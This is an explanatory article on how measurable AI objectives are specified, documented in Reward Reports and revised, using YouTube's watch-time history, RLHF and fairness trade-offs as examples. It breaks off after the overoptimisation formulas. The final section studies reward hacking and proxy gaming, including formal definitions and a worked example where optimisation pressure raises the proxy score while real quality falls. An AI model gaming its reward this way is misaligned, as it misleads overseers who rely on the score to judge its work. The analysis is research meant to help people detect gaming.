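# Measurable AI objectives and how stakeholders revise them

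## What a measurable objective is and why it may need revising

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a quantity that a computer can calculate and that developers train or tune a system to increase. A spam filter's objective might be the share of messages it sorts correctly, and a chess program's the share of games it wins. The intended goal is what the people responsible for a system, and the people it affects, want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. For many systems the intended goal is hard to measure, so the objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Specification means both the process of turning an intended goal into an objective and the result of that process. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by a system.

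No specification captures everything its writers care about, so eventually someone has to decide whether to keep the objective or change it. A fixed measure makes automatic optimisation possible and lets people compare systems and hold their makers to account. Re-examining the measure takes time and disrupts these uses, but it can correct a wrong choice of measure, which further optimisation never will.

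### How a score drives a system

In conventional programming, a person writes the instructions. In machine learning, as Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, people define the objective and choose the data, and an optimisation algorithm finds the weights (the numbers inside a neural network that turn its inputs into outputs). The system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number, and the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the number. The cycle repeats, often millions of times. Optimisation pressure is how strongly and for how long the optimiser pushes the weights towards a better score. Training uses only the score, not the intended goal, so if the score leaves out something that matters, nothing in the training pushes the system to preserve it.

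Even a simple score depends on decisions that can't be settled by mathematics alone. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list a few: whether a half-right answer earns partial credit, how much a false alarm counts relative to a miss, and whether frequent moderate mistakes are worse than rare large ones. These decisions directly affect how a system behaves. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two route planners with identical models of traffic, which will send drivers down different roads if one optimises for arrival time and the other for fuel.

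YouTube is a good everyday example because it has publicly described its objective several times. Its ranking features once aimed at views, which in practice meant clicks, so they favoured videos with enticing thumbnails whether or not anyone stayed to watch. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, reasoning in a post called *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* that watching more is a signal that people are happier with what they found. Minutes watched are thus a proxy for the intended goal, a satisfied viewer. The ranking system began to favour videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, and total time on the site rose immediately.

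An objective of this kind affects the behavior of both the software and the people whose income depends on the ranking. Some creators shortened their videos, hoping a larger share of viewers would finish them, and others padded theirs to collect more viewing minutes. YouTube told both groups that their tactics could backfire.

### Learning from rewards and from ratings

Much of the work on objectives comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, which researchers call an agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

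$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the only action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. Nobody wrote that rule, which the thermostat learned from the reward. In the standard setup, the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the agent's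 designer cannot change.

That works when somebody can write the reward down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a question about grief or tax, so developers of language models learn the reward from people instead. They show human raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Then they train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

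$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A wins half the time when the scores are equal and about 88% of the time when its score is 2 higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the language model on ratings with ordinary reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser shifts the language model's weights towards higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, Lambert puts the reward model's training data at 33,000 prompts and the final stage at 31,000. The score is a proxy for a proxy, since the reward model stands in for the raters and the raters' choices stand in for what people want. Developers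 know this and usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, to limit how far training optimises for the score. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the raters where a program can check the work directly, as with the answer to a mathematics problem. This removes the guesswork about raters, but a correct final answer may not be all that people wanted.

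### Why builders want the measure to stay put

The simplest reason to use a fixed, computable objective is that an optimiser cannot run without one. It needs a score for every attempt, and it needs those scores far faster than any committee could supply them.

Measurable objectives are also attractive because they let researchers compare methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The practice grew out of speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the American defence research agency, promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which everybody worked on the same task with the same scoring. Researchers who used to see updated results twice a year could now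 evaluate an experiment every hour. Breakthroughs stayed rare, but small improvements became visible and added up. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's adoption of the framework with turning the field away from grand claims about general intelligence and towards concrete problems, and with helping machine learning displace older, rule-based AI.

A fixed measure also lets outsiders check the work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) calls for stable shared tasks in the engineering sciences, partly for the sake of accountability. However, it favors a profile of several scores over a single average, because a method that handles noisy data well may do badly when data are scarce.

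Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, spent much of his career urging managers to question their goals, but in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) he also explains why senior managers need abstract, quantitative indicators. Local knowledge is rich, but it is private and intuitive, so only the person who holds it can use or test it. A manager who ran a large organisation on such knowledge would struggle to treat employees justly, because no two cases would be comparable. Numbers that anyone can verify by a public procedure solve that problem, though they leave out what is particular about each situation.

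These benefits last only while the measure stays the same. If the scoring changes between two versions of a system, their results are no longer comparable.

### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about such measures comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation, so they looked for a quantity they could steer that would in turn affect it. Each country tended to pick whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but they could not easily explain why the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

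At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart later recalled, in his entry *Goodhart's law* for *The Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (2015), that he had meant the line as a joke and had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He may not have been the first to make the point. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who had seen people exploit the measures used to judge them.

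Goodhart's law began as a shrewd observation and is not a theorem, but there is a mechanism behind it. People change their behavior when they know they will be judged by a number, and the old link between the number and the goal depended on how they behaved before. Goodhart adds the less familiar point that the authorities who set a target also want to show success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. Anyone in charge of an AI system's objective faces the same temptation.

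Goodhart's law matters more in machine learning because, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, training consists of making a measure into a target. A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, so Strathern's wording overstates the case if read to mean that the measure loses its value at once. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that can improve a system up to a point, past which further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Watch time fits that description rather well. It was a better guide to satisfaction than clicks, but its own faults later began to show.

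YouTube and one of its former engineers, Guillaume Chaslot, disagree about how bad those faults were. Chaslot, whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, holds that the objective rewarded conspiracy theories, because a viewer who believes that the rest of the media is lying will keep watching YouTube. In a 2021 account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company reported that demoting tabloid-style videos had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, which would mean that such videos were bad even for the proxy. It did not publish the data behind that figure. The company does accept that not all watch time is equal, and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

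### Correcting performance and questioning the goal

When a system seems to be going wrong, it may be doing badly by its objective, or the objective may be a bad one. Argyris built a theory of organisations on this difference, and he too used a thermostat as an example. A thermostat set to 68°F turns the heat on and off to hold that temperature. It corrects errors but does not evaluate the setting itself, which is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning includes that evaluation. His later article *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) describes a thermostat that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and then explore whether some other temperature would heat the room more economically.

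Lambert's thermostat learns in the machine-learning sense and may become very good at its job. In Argyris's sense, all of its learning is single-loop, because no amount of experience will change its target from 70. The same is true of a far more capable system as long as its objective stays fixed. The second loop, which revises the objective itself, has to come from elsewhere, and in current practice it mostly comes from people.

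A review is a re-examination of whether the objective is the right one, not of how well the system is meeting it. A revision is a change to the objective that follows from a review.

YouTube has revised its objective several times. When it introduced watch time, views immediately fell by 20%, so the change would have been a failure by the old objective. YouTube kept it because it thought clicks had been the wrong thing to count. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time they spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how other viewers would have responded, and it holds back some real responses to test the predictions. YouTube also decided not to recommend videos arguing that the Earth is flat, even though some viewers may be thoroughly satisfied by them.

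By September 2026, YouTube's objective had become hard to state. In *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, PPC Land (2026) reported an interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said that the aim was long-term value to the user and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". The weight on each signal now varies between viewers, and for the same viewer over time. This is probably closer to the intended goal than a count of minutes, but it is much harder for an outsider to verify, and PPC Land complained that the interview gave metaphors instead of numbers.

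Organisations do not readily revise their objectives. Argyris argues that nearly all of their learning is single-loop, and that their information systems, quality controls and audits exist to support it. They fix errors when the fix leaves the objectives unchanged and embarrasses nobody. He describes the senior managers of a large newspaper, who treated their dealings with one another as contests to win and insisted that a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. A year after they got it, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden within the new system. Even the managers who had pressed for it admitted that their rivalries were now less likely to be dealt with. This is one consultant's account of one client, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Some of the reluctance is also reasonable, because people have limited attention and,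 as Argyris grants, skilled work depends on routines that nobody stops to examine.

Whoever is responsible for an objective first specifies it and records what it leaves out. They then watch for signs that the score is rising without progress toward the intended goal. When those signs are strong enough, or on a date set in advance, they reconsider whether the objective is right. They consult stakeholders, including people who never chose to use the system, and change the measure, its weights or its limits, or the written document that guides the system's training. They also protect this process from the system itself, whose actions may influence the evidence and the people that a revision depends on.

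## Writing the first objective and recording what it leaves out

Writing an objective for an AI system is like writing a contract, in that it is hard to cover every situation. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer doesn't intend to promise delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, but the contract leaves out both conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use this example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* to introduce economists' conclusion that people can almost never write a complete contract, which would specify what each party owes in every possible situation.

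Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, argue that the same is true of reward functions, the scoring rules of reinforcement learning. They call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". (Hadfield-Menell later co-wrote a theorem on how much harm an incomplete objective can do under heavy optimisation.) If they are right, a designer has to decide which gaps to accept, and should make those gaps easy to find later.

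### Why gaps are normal

Some gaps appear because a situation never occurred to anyone. A designer who trains a robot to carry boxes across an empty room has no reason to think about vases, so the robot will knock over a vase that is later put in its path. People leave other gaps on purpose, to save effort. Lawyers stop drafting when another clause is likely to cost more than it saves, and engineers stop writing code for rare cases for the same reason.

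Contracts also leave out things that a court could not verify. The equivalent in AI is a goal that designers can describe but cannot yet turn into a working reward. For example, they can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows.

An incomplete contract is sometimes the better choice. Parties who expect to learn more may leave terms open and renegotiate, or let a judge fill the gap with hindsight. A developer can likewise release a system with a provisional objective and revise it later, but users suffer the consequences of the system's errors in the meantime. Existing guidance doesn't settle how long to wait. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that risk-management frameworks often treat setting objectives as an early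 planning step while also recommending continual refinement. According to the paper, it is an open question when a developer of general-purpose AI knows enough to set objectives at all.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also take a less obvious lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who in 1991 studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Stronger incentives for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Paying teachers by their students' test scores, for example, would push them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a designer might deliberately weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed so that less reliable signals about courtesy still have an effect, or leave out an easily measured outcome altogether. Someone reading the finished objective a year later can't tell whether the designer forgot a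 metric or dropped it on purpose.

### Where the comparison with contracts is weakest

A contract with a human contractor has to allow for her own interests, such as money and free time. An AI system's designer chooses its goal, so in principle their interests match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this difference but think it matters less once training begins, because the system then learns to increase the stated reward. Wherever that reward differs from what people want, the result resembles a conflict of interest. This seems right as a description of behavior, and it doesn't require the system to have desires. However, a developer can usually rewrite an objective without the system's consent, while an employer can't rewrite a contract without the contractor's. Revising an objective should therefore be easier than renegotiating a contract, at least while the system does nothing to influence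 the change.

The bigger difference is that courts and customs supply the terms a contract leaves out. Both parties know this when they sign, so they can accept a short agreement. A person paid by the box will still walk around the vase, even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows that breaking it could make her lose money, her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel bad about it. No court supplies the missing terms of a reward function, and the robot earns the same reward for each box whether or not it breaks the vase.

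Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They don't think designers can write the norms in directly. A rule to disturb the surroundings as little as possible fails if the boxes contain urgent supplies for trauma patients, because nobody would then care about a vase. If those patients hold the vase sacred, the right answer may change again. Language models have since learned a lot about such norms from human writing, and a current model could probably explain why the vase matters. But being able to explain a norm doesn't make it part of the objective. If the reward counts only boxes, training still pushes the system towards moving boxes.

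In a contract dispute, an independent judge reads the text, hears what the parties intended and fills the gap. A developer often fills the gaps in its own AI objective alone, and its staff may no longer remember why they made the original choices. A written record can preserve those reasons, although it can't replace an independent judge.

### Forms an objective can take

The right form for a first objective depends largely on how well anyone can check the result. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, advises designers to start from the most reliable check the task allows. If a computer can run a program against its tests, a single metric may be enough. This form is the easiest to compare and check, but it also leaves out the most.

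Many designers add several measurements together. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes rewards for an AI agent that uses Atlassian's workplace software. When the agent has to create a sub-task in a project, it earns 0.10 for each of five fields it fills in correctly, plus bonuses for taking the right steps, and loses 0.30 if it never creates the item. Partial credit helps the agent improve before it gets everything right. But the designers chose these numbers by hand, and so decided that the penalty for creating nothing should equal the reward for three correct fields.

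A designer can instead maximise one metric while keeping another within a limit. A video service might maximise watch time but cap how often it recommends videos that reviewers have judged misleading. A limit suits things the designer does not want the system to trade away, because in a weighted sum enough extra watch time can make up for any number of misleading videos. However, the cap may reduce the maximum watch time the system can achieve.

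*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) collects results on fairness showing that the loss of accuracy depends on which limit is imposed. Imagine a lender that predicts which applicants will default, in a population where half of one group and a fifth of another actually do. If the lender has to flag the same share of applicants in both groups, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 30 percentage points, the gap between their default rates. If it only has to make mistakes at equal rates in both groups, it can sometimes comply with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

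Developers can also learn the reward from people's ratings, as in RLHF. The objective then consists of a neural network's weights, so a later reviewer can't point to a specific line and dispute it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises designers who rely on a proxy to check directly that it tracks success at the real task.

A scoring rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model. It breaks good performance into written criteria, which a program or another AI model then scores. In *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for training agents that use software tools, each criterion has descriptions of failing, partial and full performance and at least one test. A reviewer can remove a bad criterion without retraining a reward model. But a quality that nobody listed doesn't count toward the score, and an AI judge may apply a criterion differently than its writer intended.

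A written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. It can cover situations that no scoring program handles, and people outside the company can read it and object. A computer can't score a model against it directly, so developers have to translate it into ratings, rubrics and tests, and each translation can lose some of the meaning. Ziosi and colleagues report that such documents guide both technical teams and the people who label training data. They also question whose values a specification contains, since companies' staff are often less diverse than the people their products reach, and companies have profits to consider.

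A developer might combine these forms by writing a specification, turning parts of it into a rubric, and using ratings for what the rubric doesn't cover.

### Keeping several metrics, and who weighs them

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics side by side and warn against combining them into one number. In their example, a technology company may hire many people from under-represented groups and then drive them away, so anyone evaluating its diversity also needs promotion and retention rates, and should listen to employees. Listening to users matters for AI too, because a designer can't foresee everything they will experience and so can't choose all the relevant metrics in advance.

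A slate of metrics should also be harder to game than a single metric. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. The reasoning is plausible, since padding a timesheet doesn't improve a lawyer's record as a mentor, but they give no figures on whether gaming fell.

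Dai and Xiao go further and defend keeping metrics that contradict each other. Their main example is a result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova about predictions such as the lender's:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that defaults, PPV is the share of flagged applicants who default, FNR is the share of defaulters the lender misses, and FPR is the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags. Suppose that in both groups 80% of flagged applicants default and the lender misses 20% of defaulters. It will then wrongly flag 20% of reliable borrowers in a group where half default, but only 5% in a group where a fifth default. Treating the groups equally on two measures of fairness, PPV and FNR, forces the lender to treat them unequally on a third, FPR. It can avoid this conflict only if its predictions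 are perfect or the groups default at the same rate.

Dai and Xiao would keep all of these metrics. They argue that different groups understand fairness differently, so deleting a metric removes somebody's understanding from the evaluation. They also compare fairness to intelligence, which psychologists measure with several tests because no single test captures it. The contradictions may be milder in practice than the theorem suggests. Dai and Xiao cite a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers accepted small disparities and found many models that came close to satisfying conflicting definitions at once.

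Their more technical argument, that training on conflicting objectives makes a system more robust, has weaker support. They cite PCGrad, a training method that raised a model's score for labelling parts of an image by 2.3 percentage points while also reducing its errors in estimating depth. But these two tasks are not rival moral ideals, and PCGrad works by removing the part of each task's training signal that conflicts with the other's, so if anything the result supports resolving conflicts.

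Whatever the merits of a slate, someone must still weigh its metrics. Dai and Xiao's own formula for training on several objectives makes this plain:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i L_i(\theta)$$

The overall loss $L$, which training is meant to reduce, is the sum of the separate losses $L_i$, each multiplied by a weight $\lambda_i$ that somebody has to choose. *ArGen* (2025), a system for training language models on ethical principles, similarly scores each answer separately for ahimsa (avoiding harm), dharma (right conduct) and helpfulness, then combines the scores using weights that its operator can set. Clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy count equally towards the helpfulness score, which is also a choice. Clifford Chance likewise has to combine seven criteria into one bonus. Ziosi and colleagues list several established techniques for weighing competing objectives but find that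 their suitability for the most advanced AI remains largely untested.

Readers also have to interpret a set of metrics carefully. *Stakeholders’ views on an institutional dashboard with metrics for responsible research* reports interviews about a set of metrics for German university medical centres. Some interviewees worried that busy people would take the numbers at face value and make too much of minor differences. Some also expected researchers to find creative ways to score well without living up to the ideals behind the metrics.

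A workable compromise is to give the optimiser one score and keep the full slate for people. MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota run, does roughly this. As Gilbert and colleagues describe it, the site ranks films by the following score:

$$0.9\cdot\text{rank}(\text{predicted rating}) + 0.1\cdot\text{rank}(\text{recent popularity})$$

The rank function puts both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Popularity is the number of ratings a film has received in the past 10 days. Earlier versions used the predicted rating alone, and the researchers added popularity because they had evidence that it made users more satisfied. They also track monthly active users and logins but do not optimise for them. Choosing the weights still requires judgement, but anyone who disagrees with the 0.9 can see it and object.

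### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues describe MovieLens in a Reward Report, a format they designed. Designers write the report before they release a system and keep updating it while people use it. Its six parts cover basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions around the system, the technical implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

A few entries matter most to someone who later reviews the objective. Designers state the goal in words, justify their approach against alternatives such as hand-written rules, and list known ways similar systems have gamed their rewards. They separate the performance metrics in the reward from the oversight metrics that people monitor, and explain why the oversight metrics are not in the reward. They name the stakeholders, including those whose interests they do not intend to consider, and explain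 how people can contest the system's decisions. They also set a date for revisiting the report, name events that would trigger an earlier review, and record each change and the reason for it in a changelog.

Gilbert and colleagues used Meta's public documents and correspondence with its designers to fill in a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. It is hard to tell from the report what Meta was optimising. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and automatic classifiers judged whether a conversation was safe and whether a user was acting in bad faith. The entry on reward details lists minimising safety risk. The entry on goals lists keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback and a sustainable mix of the two, and adds that Meta might prioritise or reinterpret any of them after release.

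Meta's approach works only if users' reactions reflect the quality of the replies, and the report gives reasons to doubt that they do. Users reacted positively to the largest version of the chatbot only 4% of the time and flagged its messages as off topic about 1% of the time. If people respond only to exceptional messages, the chatbot could be much worse than the feedback suggests. Meta also tested it with paid workers, whose conversations lasted only 15 messages. When workers later rated a sample of users' conversations, they agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, but often for different reasons. With a smaller version of the chatbot, workers were more likely than users to complain that it had ignored the topic, while users were more likely to complain that it had been rude.

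Other entries contain little information. Outsiders can find such gaps by working through the template, but only the developer can fill them. The entry on rejected alternatives has little beyond references to Meta's research papers. Meta had not specified what evidence would make it reconsider the design, so Gilbert and colleagues could only guess that a scandal might, like the one over Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting offensive messages. A user who objected to BlenderBot 3's behavior could vote down a message or write to the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where response times varied widely. By January 2023 there were no revisions to record.

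Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other documentation. They illustrate it with an invented system that manages traffic at a Californian freeway exit. In April, officials record that the system is holding back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward unchanged. In June, residents of a nearby town complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials look through the changelog, connect the two problems and set up a task force that includes the drivers' side. The example is a good explanation of how the log should work, but it can't show that a real agency would use one so well.

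Model cards, by contrast, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, report how a trained model performs, for whom it works less well and what its makers intend it for. A card describes a model at one moment and does not record why the designers chose its objective or what would lead them to change it. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue that model cards would have done little to explain BlenderBot 3, because it combined several models and classifiers that affected one another, and a separate card for each would not show how they failed together. Gilbert helped invent the Reward Report, so this is partly a case for his own proposal, but the three also criticise Reward Reports for failing to track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They suggest linking the reports to standard tests and a steady flow of user complaints.

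They also use environmental impact statements as a warning about documentation. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write these statements for major projects and respond to public comments on them. This opened up the agencies' decisions, but the statements often became justifications for projects instead of checks on them. Comments have also grown enormously in number, and one project in 2020 drew about 59,000. A Reward Report could also become a justification instead of a check if a company treats it as a form to complete before launch.

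No AI company appears to have published a Reward Report on its own system. Gilbert and colleagues planned a workshop where participants would write example reports and improve the template. Lambert teaches the format in *Deep RL Course documentation* and says that, because the companies with the most influential systems face little regulation, "the burden of documentation falls on the public". Model cards are better known, though Ziosi and colleagues describe even their adoption as uneven.

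The idea of keeping a history of the reward reappears in a more technical form in *Reward Engine*, which stores every version of its rubric with the version it came from, the criteria that changed, the tests and the reasons for selecting it. This record would help an engineer trace a fault. It has a place for a user's amendments, but not for recording who else the agent's work affects or how they could object.

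### A specimen for a video service

The entries below are invented, in the spirit of the Reward Report. They are for a service that is about to switch its objective from clicks to watch time, as YouTube did in 2012.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Objective | Minutes watched per visit |
| Intended goal | Viewers who are glad afterwards that they spent the time |
| Rejected alternatives | Clicks, because they reward misleading thumbnails. Survey ratings, because too few viewers answer. |
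| Assumptions | Viewers watch longer when they like what they find. Creators will not change their videos much to suit the new measure. |
| Known omissions | Whether videos are accurate; lost sleep; effects on people who don't use the service |
| Oversight metrics | Satisfaction in a monthly survey; viewing after midnight; average video length; complaints. Survey samples are too small to score individual videos. |
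| Evidence that would trigger a review | Watch time rises for two quarters while surveyed satisfaction falls, or average video length rises by 20% without higher satisfaction |
| Who can contest | Any viewer or creator can file an objection. A panel of viewers, creators and outside experts can demand a review. |
| Next scheduled review | Six months after launch |
| Changelog | Version 1.0: minutes replace clicks. We expect total views to fall and visits to grow longer. |

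Without the prediction in the changelog, a sharp fall in views like YouTube's could look like a failure. YouTube's creators also broke the assumption about their behavior by padding or shortening their videos. The service would do better to track the full distribution of video lengths than the average, which might not reveal these tactics because their effects partly cancel out.

The thresholds of two quarters and 20% are guesses. If the company fixes them before launch, it can't pick them later to suit the results, but it will sometimes hold a review over what turns out to be noise.

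## Finding out that the measure is being gamed

A company can list in advance the evidence that would make it reconsider an objective, but someone still has to recognise that evidence when it appears. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. This makes the evidence hard to recognise because the score rises just as it would if the system were improving. When the proxy is a training reward, researchers call this gaming reward hacking.

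### How pressure spoils a useful proxy

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small numerical example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Before training, it gives the first answer 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%. The answers' chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The developer can't observe these chances, so it trains the model on a proxy reward. The proxy gives 60% weight to real acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the rare third answer gets the maximum score. The resulting rewards are 0.62 for the first answer, 0.48 for the second and 0.64 for the third.

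Training with a drift penalty, as developers usually do in RLHF, turns the starting probability $\pi_0(z)$ of each answer $z$ into a new probability $\pi(z)$:

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Here $r(z)$ is the answer's proxy reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure. Dividing each result by the total for all three answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gans calculates the acceptability at the two extremes, and the other figures come from the same formula.

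| $\beta$ | Share of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Mean proxy reward | Mean acceptability | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 89%, 5%, 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.35 |
| 0.0125 | 83%, 0%, 17% | 0.623 | 0.816 | −1.00 |
| 0.00625 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 | −1.00 |
| Limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | undefined |

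Mild pressure helps because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which the proxy correctly ranks higher. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the proxy reward can rise further only if the third answer replaces the first. The third answer's proxy reward is only 0.02 higher, but at a $\beta$ of 0.00625 the formula multiplies its odds relative to the first by about 25, which is enough to make up for how rare it was at the start. Below a $\beta$ of roughly 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one. The mean proxy reward still rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

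### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total it would get from the true reward, which captures the intended goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

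$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. In Gans's example, always giving the first answer and always giving the third are such a pair, so the proxy was hackable before training began.

Skalse and colleagues show which omissions from a reward are safe, using the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, omissions are safe if together they matter no more than any single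 thing the reward includes. This is a useful test for a list of known omissions, although few real lists would pass it.

The safe version also stops being safe if the robot can act at random. The robot would earn more from that reward by cleaning the attic one day in ten than by cleaning the kitchen every day, though the owner would much prefer the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomised policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. If the list of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies can exist, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition that Skalse and colleagues gave for this. Language models pick their words by probability, so they are closer to the randomised case.

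If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy hackable is not much of a warning. The definition covers any possible loss, however small, whether or not training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a conservative definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict one from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the starting policy. Gans's proxy is hackable by this definition too, since maximising it gives a true reward of 0.4, below the starting policy's 0.743. But a developer who stopped at a $\beta$ of 0.05 would have got a good result from it, so how far to optimise a proxy matters as much as which proxy to use.

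### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used its choices to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

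They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. The gain in gold score, $R$, fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

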